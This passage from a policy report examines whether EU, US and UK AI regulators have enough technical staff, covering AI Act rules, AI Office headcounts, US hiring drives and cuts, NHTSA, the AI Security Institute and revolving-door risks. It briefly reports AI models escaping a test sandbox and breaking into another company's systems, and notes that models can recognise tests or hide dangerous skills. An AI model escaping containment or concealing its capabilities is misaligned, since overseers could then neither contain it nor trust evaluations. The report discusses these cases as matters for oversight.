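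The committee also depends on the plaintiffs, who approve its staff, budget and work plan. A future administration that lost interest in the case could weaken the committee by approving fewer hires. The committee exists largely to help the plaintiffs enforce the order, so a judge can't assume its advice is neutral.

The main drawback of a committee of this kind is that it starts work late. Mehta could appoint one only after ruling against Google, nearly four years after the lawsuit began. In 2023, the witnesses did not tell the court that chatbots might soon compete with search, and there was no committee yet to do so.

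## Staffing the EU's AI regulators

A regulator with permanent staff can look into a problem before anyone sues, whereas Mehta's committee had to wait for a court ruling. But the staff must understand what they are looking at. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office and authorities in the 27 member states do this work.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. For most other AI systems, each country needs two kinds of authority, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A notifying authority approves the organizations that assess high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market.

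In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and changed how supervision is divided between Brussels and the member states. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office also supervises most systems whose maker developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A German authority would oversee a hiring tool that a small German company built on an OpenAI model, but the AI Office would oversee one that OpenAI made and sold itself. National authorities generally still supervise AI that helps judges decide cases, whoever makes it.

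Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. The Office can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot makers have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and companies have had to label deepfakes.

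Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start on the same day. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the postponed rules would have started. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

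### The duty to employ people who understand AI

Article 70 is the Act's main rule on regulators' competence. The current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 70*) requires each member state to give its authorities enough "permanently available" staff whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of AI technologies. The staff must also know about data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must assess these competence and resource requirements every year and update them if necessary. Every two years, they must report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate.

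The 2026 amendments changed none of this. They changed only paragraph 8 of the article, on the guidance authorities give to businesses. But they did loosen the Act's rule on AI literacy for companies, which now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

Article 70 requires authorities to have some permanent in-house expertise, so they can't meet it by calling in an outside expert for each case. In that respect it is stricter than anything that applies to judges. The yearly review is also better than a fixed number of training hours. In 2024 a government might have asked for people who could test a classifier for bias, and a review today should add people who can inspect an AI agent's logs.

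The article doesn't specify how many people are enough or define in-depth understanding. The staff need the listed skills only as a group, so an authority with one machine learning engineer and thirty lawyers could argue that it complies. Nobody has to test whether that engineer is still up to date three years later. The government that funds the authority also decides whether the funding is adequate. The Commission can only pass its report to a board of national representatives, which may make recommendations.

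The Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office itself receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The recital (the explanatory text before the articles) calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the binding article does not mention permanent staff, and it makes the duty subject to the EU's budget procedure. It is hard to see how anyone could use this article to demand more money if the budget is too small.

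### What is known about national authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's public list gave a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 countries. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities.

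The first reports on staff and money were due on the same day in August 2025, when many countries had no confirmed authority to report on. Director-General Roberto Viola reminded governments of the deadline in the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter dated 25 June 2025. Its annex contains detailed questions about the authorities' legal powers and independence, and about the expertise available to notifying authorities, but only one sentence about the report on resources. That sentence repeats the wording of the Act and sets no format. One country could therefore count everyone who spends an afternoon a week on AI while another counts only full-time specialists, and the Commission would struggle to compare their figures.

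The Act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports, and no government appears to have done so. National AI regulators will eventually supervise most high-risk AI, but there seems to be no public EU-wide figure for how many people work for them or how many of those people have a technical background.

The next reports are due on 2 August 2027, only four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply. If a report shows that a country has no one who can examine a hiring tool, that will probably be too little time to recruit someone. The Commission could ask for an earlier update, ideally with the number of technical staff, their skills and the number of vacant posts.

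Many countries also plan to divide market surveillance among several authorities. This puts products under regulators who understand them, such as medical devices under a medical regulator, but it spreads scarce AI expertise very thinly. A country with eight authorities must either hire AI specialists for each one or let them share a team, and a small country will have little choice but to share.

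### Counting the AI Office's staff

The figures for the AI Office are better, though they count different things. Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Act and wanted a much bigger office, gives an early figure in *Getting serious about AI rules*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a count from about autumn 2025, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported a further hiring plan that November in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave new figures in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The rest come from press coverage of the August deadline, including The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing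 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| Date | People in post | Posts planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act | Not given | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 35 by the end of the year | Transformer |
| November 2025 | Not given | 53, mainly for centralized enforcement | Bertuzzi |
| 2026, before August | More than 140, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit | Not given | Pisonero Hernández |
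| Late July 2026 | 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models | Not given | The Next Web |
| Late July 2026 | 71 in the two enforcement units | About 40 during 2027 | Politis |

Not all of the Office's 140 staff enforce the Act. The European Commission's web page about the Office lists six units, some of which promote AI instead of enforcing the Act, including those for AI and robotics research and "AI for Societal Good". The two units that enforce the Act are Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. They had 71 staff in July 2026, about half of the Office's total. Voss counted about 30 at the end of 2024, so the number has more than doubled if the two figures cover the same kind of work.

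Virkkunen's spring figure of more than 40 people in the safety unit doesn't match the July figure of 36. The unit may have shrunk just before it got its powers, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or staff on loan from elsewhere who were left out of the later count. If 36 is right, the compliance unit had about 35 people.

Planned posts are a poor guide to how many people will arrive. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Months into 2026, Virkkunen put the total at just over 140. The figures are approximate and some staff will have left in the meantime, but the Office seems to have grown by only about half as much as planned.

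News reports can mistake vacancies for new staff, as seems to have happened with the AI Office's latest recruitment drive. On 31 July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The official call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), estimates about 40 openings over 2027. Applications were open until 8 September, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the budget. McNeil may have meant a separate group who had already been hired, but the numbers are so close that these were probably the same posts, which had not yet been filled.

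Nobody has published a full breakdown of technical and legal staff. Virkkunen said most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which means at least 21 people if the unit had more than 40. Transformer reports that the Office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two hiring rounds in 2024. The new call covers technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but doesn't break down the 40 posts by role.

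Even "technical background" is too broad to be very informative. A cybersecurity specialist may be excellent at judging whether a developer protects its models from theft, yet have no idea whether a test of biological knowledge was too easy. The call seems to account for this by describing ten kinds of technology specialist, including model evaluators, chip experts and forecasters. With 40 posts shared among four professions, some of the ten will probably get one person or none.

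### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found jobs at the Office advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very low taxes. That is a good salary for a researcher at a European university, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete for people from the private sector.

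Low pay can't be the whole explanation, since some specialists evidently accept it to work on rules that bind every large developer. Early recruits to the safety unit included a researcher from Oxford, an employee of Google and a scientist from Britain's AI Security Institute. But the Commission makes it hard for such specialists to join.

Candidates must be EU citizens and have a satisfactory command of a second EU language. Transformer also describes political pressure to keep a balance among 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubted that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said there are few European AI specialists and that many of them move to the United States, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

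The hiring procedure takes months. An applicant for one of the new posts fills in a form and registers separately in a central EU database. When a post becomes free, officials look for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer. Someone who applied in September 2026 might start work well into 2027, after developers have released several more models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also funds Transformer's publisher, said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

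Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, which seems to be the same job. The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for much of its first two years, including while experts were drafting the code of practice for model developers.

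The new contracts last one year at first and can run for up to six years in total. A one-year contract in Brussels is a deterrent for a specialist who already has a permanent job. It is also hard to reconcile with the Omnibus recital's call for permanent staff.

Fixed terms bring in people with fresh knowledge but require constant recruitment. The Office would have to replace about seven of the 40 people a year if they all stayed for the full six years, and about 13 if they stayed for three years on average. With a procedure this slow, several posts would always be vacant. Departing staff also take with them their memory of what a developer promised in its last report, which officials need to notice when the promise is missing from the next one. A sensible mix would be permanent case managers and fixed-term specialists in current models, whose first contracts would last at least three years.

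### How many people would be enough

Critics usually call for many more staff. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, and they had about a third of that in July 2026. More recently, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). It concluded that the planned staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. If all 40 new posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027, some of whom will work on chatbots and deepfakes rather than on models.

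An estimate like this depends heavily on how thoroughly officials are supposed to check each developer's work. As an illustration, if the Office received 36 Model Reports and major updates a year, and five people spent six weeks on each, the work would take 270 person-months, or 27 people working ten months a year. If each review took three months because the team repeated some of the developer's tests, the Office would need 54 people. Neither figure includes investigations, incidents or the systems that the Omnibus has just added to the Office's duties. A unit of 36 people could therefore read the reports carefully but would struggle to test many of the claims in them.

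The critics have a strong case that the Office is too small, though most of them also want tougher enforcement, which gives them a reason to overstate how many staff it needs. Five MEPs from different political groups, including Voss, wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that complaints about resources and the pace of enforcement continued in October.

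The Commission has mostly responded in public with more numbers. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied with the staff figures and said the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. That was a reasonable start, but Müller had asked what the Office could do, which staff numbers don't measure.

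### The scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 independent members advises the AI Office. The Commission chooses them for their up-to-date scientific and technical knowledge of AI. According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, their terms began in June 2026 and last two years, which should help keep the panel's knowledge current.

Article 68 of the AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to file a public declaration of interests. This is stricter than the rules for many court experts, but the article doesn't mention research grants or free computing from a developer. The declarations should at least let outsiders look for such ties.

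The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole EU. Normally the Office evaluates a model itself only when the developer's documents don't contain enough information. An alert gives the Office separate grounds for an evaluation, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry it out. The Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but officials who ignored one would have to explain why if the model later caused harm.

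This power makes the panel a useful check on the Office's competence, because an outsider can point out a danger the staff have missed. Neither a technical adviser nor a Rule 706 expert can do this for a judge, since both wait until the judge asks for help. But panel members have other jobs and see less of a developer's confidential material than the Office does, so they may learn of a problem only when everyone else does.

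The panel had held its first meeting by late July 2026. No alert appears to have become public since, but too few months have passed for that to mean much.

National authorities can also consult the panel, though they may have to pay a fee, which the Omnibus set at the rate the Commission pays. A country with few specialists could get good advice this way without hiring anyone, as long as somebody at its authority knows when to ask.

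### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount ranks below the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels because it doesn't show whether staff have been trained or whether the training worked. It is still useful, because an office with no biologists can't assess a biology test. A better staffing report would list how many people have each skill, how many left during the year, how long vacancies lasted, and when the technical staff last built or tested a model themselves.

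Skilled staff also need access to AI models and information about incidents. The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Mythos. That same month, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". More engineers in Brussels would not have learned of the break-in any sooner unless someone had told them.

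The Office's powers to demand documents and access should help with this, and how it uses them will be the first real evidence of its competence. Its first formal requests to developers, in August, were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks was misleading because the requests were more demanding than that suggests. This is mildly encouraging, since asking a difficult question takes some knowledge, but it matters more whether the officials could tell a good answer from an evasive one.

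Fines will be a poor measure of the regulators' competence, at least for the first few years. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph points out. Few fines could mean that developers are obeying the law or that officials are missing violations. A large fine would be more informative once the EU's Court of Justice had examined the reasoning behind it, which could take years.

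The Office's own tests of models would show more. If its evaluators found a dangerous skill that a developer's report had missed, we would know they had added something. If they found nothing, the models might be safe or the tests too weak. The Office could reduce this doubt by first training a model to hide a dangerous skill and checking whether its staff could find it with the same tests.

Some evidence will become public automatically. When the Office finds that an AI system it supervises has broken the rules, or accepts a binding promise from the company, it must publish the main content of the decision. When a national authority asks it to look into such a system, it must say within four months whether it will act. If the authorities disclose their requests, outsiders could at least measure how quickly the Office responds.

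Much of the work on general-purpose models may never become visible in this way. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions in which its staff question a developer about how it follows the rules. These may well be the quickest way to fix a problem, and a developer will speak more freely in private. But if an official accepts a weak explanation, nobody outside the meeting will know. The Office could publish a yearly summary, without naming companies, of how many safety claims its staff challenged, how many the developers then corrected or withdrew, and how many the staff accepted that later turned out to be wrong.

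## Technical staff in the US and British governments

The European Commission has struggled to hire AI specialists quickly. The US government hired a few hundred in a year, but most of them were gone within months of a change of president. Britain put many of its specialists in an institute that tests AI models but has no power over the companies that make them.

### The American hiring drive

In October 2023, President Biden ordered federal agencies to recruit people who understood AI. The "National AI Talent Surge" was meant to help the government use AI, build the capacity to regulate it, and support research. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that agencies hired more than 150 people directly in the first five months, and that programmes which place technologists across government hired another 22. Agencies outside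 the Defense Department planned to add more than 500 by September 2025.

Two changes made hiring easier. Agencies could skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for some AI jobs, and did so for about 30% of their AI vacancies. They could also hire temporary staff for up to four years. Interest was strong, with AI-related job applications to the technology programmes nearly quadrupling on average in the month after Biden's order.

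By October 2024 the White House had counted 250 hires, according to Lawfare. That figure includes lawyers, sociologists, product managers and recruiters as well as engineers, because the Task Force counted all "AI and AI-enabling" roles. The Task Force's hiring table sorts people by how they joined, so it does not show how many oversaw AI. Its examples of their work include strengthening the electricity grid and speeding up permits. Some wrote policy on how the government itself could use AI safely. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) describes others who worked on Social Security waiting times, tax filing and veterans' medical records. Probably only a minority ever had to judge an AI system that a company had built and wanted to defend.

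### The losses of 2025

Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit about 250 of the specialists, told Bennett in April 2025 that about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in government. This is one recruiter's estimate, and Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but several other former officials also said that most of the specialists had left.

New specialists were easy to dismiss because federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, with weaker job protection. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, aimed its first cuts at people on probation or fixed terms. When a government has just hired its AI experts, nearly all of them are in those two groups, so cuts like these remove the people with the most current knowledge, even if that isn't the aim.

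The US government also lost whole technical teams. DOGE took over the US Digital Service, which had employed more than 200 technologists and support staff, and Musk closed 18F, a technology office that had helped build the tax agency's free filing program.

Across the US government, almost 20,000 technology employees left under pressure in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the government as a whole had lost more than 387,000 employees by March 2026 and hired about 123,000. It also reports that the agency that defends infrastructure against cyberattacks had lost nearly 40% of its staff in a year.

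### The Tech Force

The administration soon began recruiting technologists again. In April 2025 its budget office told agencies to recruit people who had designed and run AI systems. In December the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force, which offers early-career engineers two years in government at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. An older programme for similar recruits, the US Digital Corps, paid $86,000 in Washington but led to a permanent job.

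The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tests and screens all Tech Force applicants, and agencies then choose from a shared list (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). This should save each agency from running its own competition. The target for the first group was 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March 2026.

| Date | People counted | Who they were |
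|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | At least 172 | Hires under the Talent Surge |
| October 2024 | 250 | Hires under the Talent Surge |
| April 2025 | About 25 | Talent Surge hires still in government, by Quirarte's estimate |
| May 2026 | 10 | Tech Force members at work, out of 180 to 200 hired |
| June 2026 | About 60 | Tech Force members at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 | Tech Force members at work |

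The last two figures come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, had told Nextgov/FCW in May that government hiring "does take time". Most of the early delay came after OPM had found the candidates. Agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list, their personnel offices were unsure which rules applied, and new recruits then waited to be cleared to start. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval programme for cloud software, wrote publicly that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave for doing so.

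Hiring five hundred engineers in under a year is still a respectable result. It is twice as many as the Talent Surge had hired by October 2024, which suggests that higher pay and central screening work once agencies get used to them. The new engineers replace only a fortieth of the technology workers who left in 2025, though many of those workers had done routine computing work unrelated to AI.

The Tech Force does less for oversight than its size suggests, because OPM set it up to "modernize the federal government". Kupor planned to have some members look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. The recruits are also inexperienced. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the skills the government normally expects at that pay grade. An engineer two years out of college may know the newest models well but will rarely have seen a company present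 weak evidence as a finding.

### A regulator that lost a quarter of its staff

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and orders recalls, so it has to judge the software that drives cars. Its staffing is unusually well documented.

NHTSA had about 800 employees in early 2025, after growing by 30% under Biden. That February it dismissed 4% of them (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). Many of the roughly 30 people dismissed had assessed the risks of self-driving cars, according to a Financial Times story summarized by TechYes. Their team was new, so the dismissal of staff on probation affected it heavily. One of those dismissed told the newspaper that the cuts could weaken the agency's ability to understand the technology.

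Far more people then accepted payments to leave. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a Reuters report that NHTSA was shrinking from 772 employees at the end of May to 555, a fall of 28%. In February the agency had stressed that it was still considerably larger than before Biden. Its 30% growth to 800 under Biden implies that it started with about 615 employees, so by the summer it was smaller than before he took office.

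NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows where the losses fell. It counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one person.

| Area of work | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 484 | 390 | 368 |
| Driver behaviour | 217 | 146 | 120 |
| Grants to states | 81 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 782 | 590 | 544 |

Vehicle safety, which includes automated driving, lost 19% of its staff between 2025 and 2026, while the agency's other two areas together lost 33%. The agency therefore seems to have protected its engineers somewhat, but these figures don't distinguish staff who can read driving software from staff who run crash tests.

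### What the auditors found

Before the cuts, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined whether the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, had the skills to oversee automated cars, trains and planes. The people GAO interviewed for its report, *Automated Technologies* (2020), said the work required engineering, data analysis, cybersecurity and regulatory expertise, including an understanding of software code.

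The department had surveyed some of its staff in 2016 and 2020 and found skill gaps, including in regulatory expertise. It had not surveyed its data analysts or cybersecurity staff, so it didn't know what skills they lacked. It had also failed to track whether it was closing the gaps it had found. GAO made four recommendations. The most important was to assess skill gaps in the jobs that oversee automated technology.

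In January 2026, more than five years later, all four GAO recommendations were still open. The Department of Transportation told GAO that it had not assessed the gaps and would do so once it had a workforce planner, but gave no date for either. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that June, repeated the complaint and added that the department still needed a comprehensive plan for its work on automated vehicles.

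Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had cut no safety-critical employees. That may be true if he meant air traffic controllers and inspectors. Nobody could have known whether it was true of staff working on automated driving, because the department had never established which skills its employees had. GAO's findings cover the whole department, however, so NHTSA may know more about its own engineers than the department does.

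The case also suggests how little a duty to review skills, like the one in the EU's AI Act, achieves on its own.

### Did the cuts slow NHTSA down?

NHTSA's defect investigators collect and review data on possible defects, choose which to investigate, and manage any recalls. They aim to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis within a year. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited this process (DOT OIG, 2023). Of 35 investigations sampled from 2018 to 2021, 33 missed their deadlines, according to Motor1. NHTSA was therefore routinely late well before the staff cuts, and restoring its 2024 staffing would not by itself solve the problem.

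After the staff cuts began, NHTSA opened more investigations than before, at least at first. *Open for Business*, by Sidley, a law firm that advises carmakers, counts one new investigation in the first two months of the Trump administration, then 28 from mid-March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same months of 2024.

But opening an investigation takes much less engineering work than finishing one. Suppose each investigator can complete two cases a year. An agency with 20 investigators can keep up with 40 new cases a year. If it loses four investigators and opens 50 cases a year, it looks busier from outside, but its backlog grows by 18 cases a year. We would need the completion times of investigations opened since 2025 to know whether this is happening at NHTSA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general could produce them, but its *Semiannual Report to Congress*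 (2026) lists no audit of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026.

Exemption requests also test NHTSA's capacity. Federal standards assume that a car has a human driver, so they cover things like mirrors, sun visors and the position of the controls. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel must ask NHTSA for an exemption. Duffy admitted that this process had been "rightly criticized for taking years", and NHTSA has since streamlined it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, won approval in the summer of 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the process and was soon under investigation, according to *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a column very hostile to Musk.

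A faster exemption could mean that NHTSA has cut pointless paperwork, or that fewer people are checking the company's safety case. To find out which, someone would have to compare the questions officials asked Zoox with those they asked earlier applicants.

Meanwhile, the work is getting harder. NHTSA has started writing what it calls the world's first performance standards for automated driving, and is updating its main safety guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. By law, its standards must be objective. For a seat belt, that means an engineer can pull on it with a set force and get the same result every time. An equivalent test for driving software has to specify the traffic, the weather and the behaviour of pedestrians, and the company may update the software a week after it passes. NHTSA, which has 390 people working on vehicle safety, can probably write such a standard,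 but it is much less certain that it can also keep the standard current while investigating Tesla, Waymo and others.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has tried to avoid the usual obstacles to government hiring by building a research laboratory, the AI Security Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests advanced models, studies how to make them safer and informs governments about the risks.

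The AI Security Institute recruited well from the start. Its *Third progress report*, from the institute's early months, mentions leaders hired from DeepMind and Oxford, 23 new researchers and the first tests of models before release. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Pay is part of the explanation. According to a copy of one of the institute's job adverts on Jobs Radar, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, split between a base salary and a "technical allowance". The job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The government pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, but nothing on the allowance. For someone with a base of £70,000 and an allowance of £50,000, the contribution would be about £20,300 a year, compared with £34,800 if the whole £120,000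 were base salary. The allowance therefore lets the institute offer a competitive wage without paying pension contributions on all of it.

As in Brussels, these salaries are still far below what the leading developers pay. But the institute can offer other things researchers value, such as colleagues who understand the work and early access to models. It also takes people on secondment (a loan from another employer) and on consulting contracts, so a specialist can spend a year there without giving up a career elsewhere.

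The institute's number of staff is impressive, but it doesn't show how long they stay. If a typical researcher left after two years, the institute would have to replace half its technical staff every year.

The more important limit is that the institute is not a regulator. It can't fine a developer or stop a model's release, and it can test the model beforehand only if the developer cooperates. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers, but the institute has nearly three times as many technical staff as the office's unit for evaluating advanced models had in total. The gap in testing capacity is smaller than that, because some of the institute's technical staff work on safeguards and other research.

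One argument for separating research from enforcement is that developers may show more to researchers who can't punish them. Good scientists may also prefer research to enforcement. The drawback is that a finding changes nothing unless the developer accepts it or somebody with power acts on it.

In Britain, that somebody is often an existing regulator. Ofcom enforces online safety law, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Suppose the institute finds that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards, and Ofcom is investigating a children's chatbot built on that model. Ofcom needs its own technical staff to work out whether the chatbot uses the version the institute tested, and whether the company's own filters block the trick. Lending institute researchers to regulators for a few months at a time would help, and would create fewer conflicts of interest than borrowing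 staff from industry.

### The American counterpart

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government science agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Like the British institute, it was set up to evaluate models and work with developers rather than to regulate them.

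Staff at the US institute had much less protection from politics. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees from NIST, which had a staff of roughly 3,400. Fortune (2025) noted that this could be fatal for the institute, because most of its staff were still in their first year. The British institute changed its name in 2025 as well, from "Safety" to "Security", but remained central to government policy.

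Evaluators learn from experience which tests a model can pass by recognizing them. Replacements hired a year later, even if equally capable, would have to learn this again. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the Biden White House's AI office, told Bennett that many people would also hesitate to work for the government again.

### People who move between industry and government

Nearly every arrangement here relies on people who have worked for technology companies or soon will. Jonathan Morrison, who now leads NHTSA, was its chief counsel and then worked for Apple before Trump nominated him, according to CBT News. The British institute advertises how many of its senior staff came from the leading developers. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, help train Tech Force members, and Kupor's agency encourages companies to value Tech Force experience when those members apply for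 jobs.

The case for hiring officials from AI developers is that developers keep much of their best knowledge private, so someone who trained models last year will know things that no course or manual contains.

The Tech Force shows how far a government may go to get technical staff. Companies can lend it managers, who take leave from their jobs. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let these managers keep their deferred pay while they work for the government. Nextgov/FCW reports that the plan made ethics experts nervous. Technology companies often defer pay by giving employees shares over several years. A manager who is due $500,000 in shares gains $25,000 if the price rises by 5%, and so could profit from a government decision that helps the company. Few decisions about a government website would move the share price of a company like Nvidia, so this risk may be tolerable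 in the Tech Force. It would be much harder to defend in an office that evaluates the company's products.

Research on other regulators suggests that the danger is real but depends on the job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Reviewing patent applications is much like reviewing AI safety reports, because in both cases an official has to decide whether a company's technical claim is good enough.

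Ed deHaan and colleagues found more reassuring results in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps to show their skill. The exceptions included some sign of leniency among lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the regulator.

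The difference may be due to how visible the work is. Trial lawyers work in public, and winning impresses future employers. A patent examiner's generous decision is one of thousands, and hardly anyone but the applicant notices it. Similarly, few people would notice if an official accepted a weak explanation from an AI developer in a private meeting. Publishing more of that official's reasoning would therefore reduce the risk of such leniency without barring anyone from the job.

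Secondments to a testing body create another problem, because a researcher on loan from a developer learns how the government's tests work and then returns to a company that has to pass them. Even if the researcher leaks nothing deliberately, knowing what evaluators look for could shape how the company trains and presents its next model. The institute could let secondees build testing tools and study general questions, while permanent staff choose the final test questions and assess the secondee's employer.

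Long bans on returning to industry would be safer, but they would make technical staff harder to recruit. The Google search committee's members can't work for most leading AI developers for a year after they leave, and a young engineer on government pay has less reason to accept that than a well-paid committee member does. Governments would do better to bar most technical staff from work involving a former employer or any company they are negotiating a job with, and to require them to sell their shares in AI developers before they start.

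Industry can also influence a regulator without anyone changing jobs. When DOGE cut NHTSA's staff in February 2025, the agency was investigating Tesla, which Musk ran. NHTSA told Fortune (2025) that it would enforce the law on all manufacturers, and CBT News reported that it was unclear how directly Musk was involved in the cuts. The increase in new investigations later that year is some evidence that the agency was not intimidated. Even so, rules on junior engineers' shareholdings achieve little if the head of a company under investigation can help decide how many investigators the agency has.

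## Who is qualified to audit an AI system

A government without enough technical staff can require companies to hire outside auditors. The regulator then needs less expertise, provided the auditors are competent. But anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, whereas in most countries the person who signs a large company's financial audit has passed years of examinations and appears on a public register.

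### Independence without a licence

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment on all issues within the scope" of the audit. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the definition excludes anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer, or has a significant financial interest in the tool's use.

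The rule requires no licence, examination or experience, so a professor of statistics and a consultant who has only just learned the formula are equally eligible. Nobody checks whether auditors understand the tool before they start work, although one could argue that people who don't understand a tool can't judge it.

The city reduced the need for skill by prescribing the arithmetic. As the law blog Byte Back explains, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people in each sex and racial or ethnic category, and compares these rates. The result is the impact ratio:

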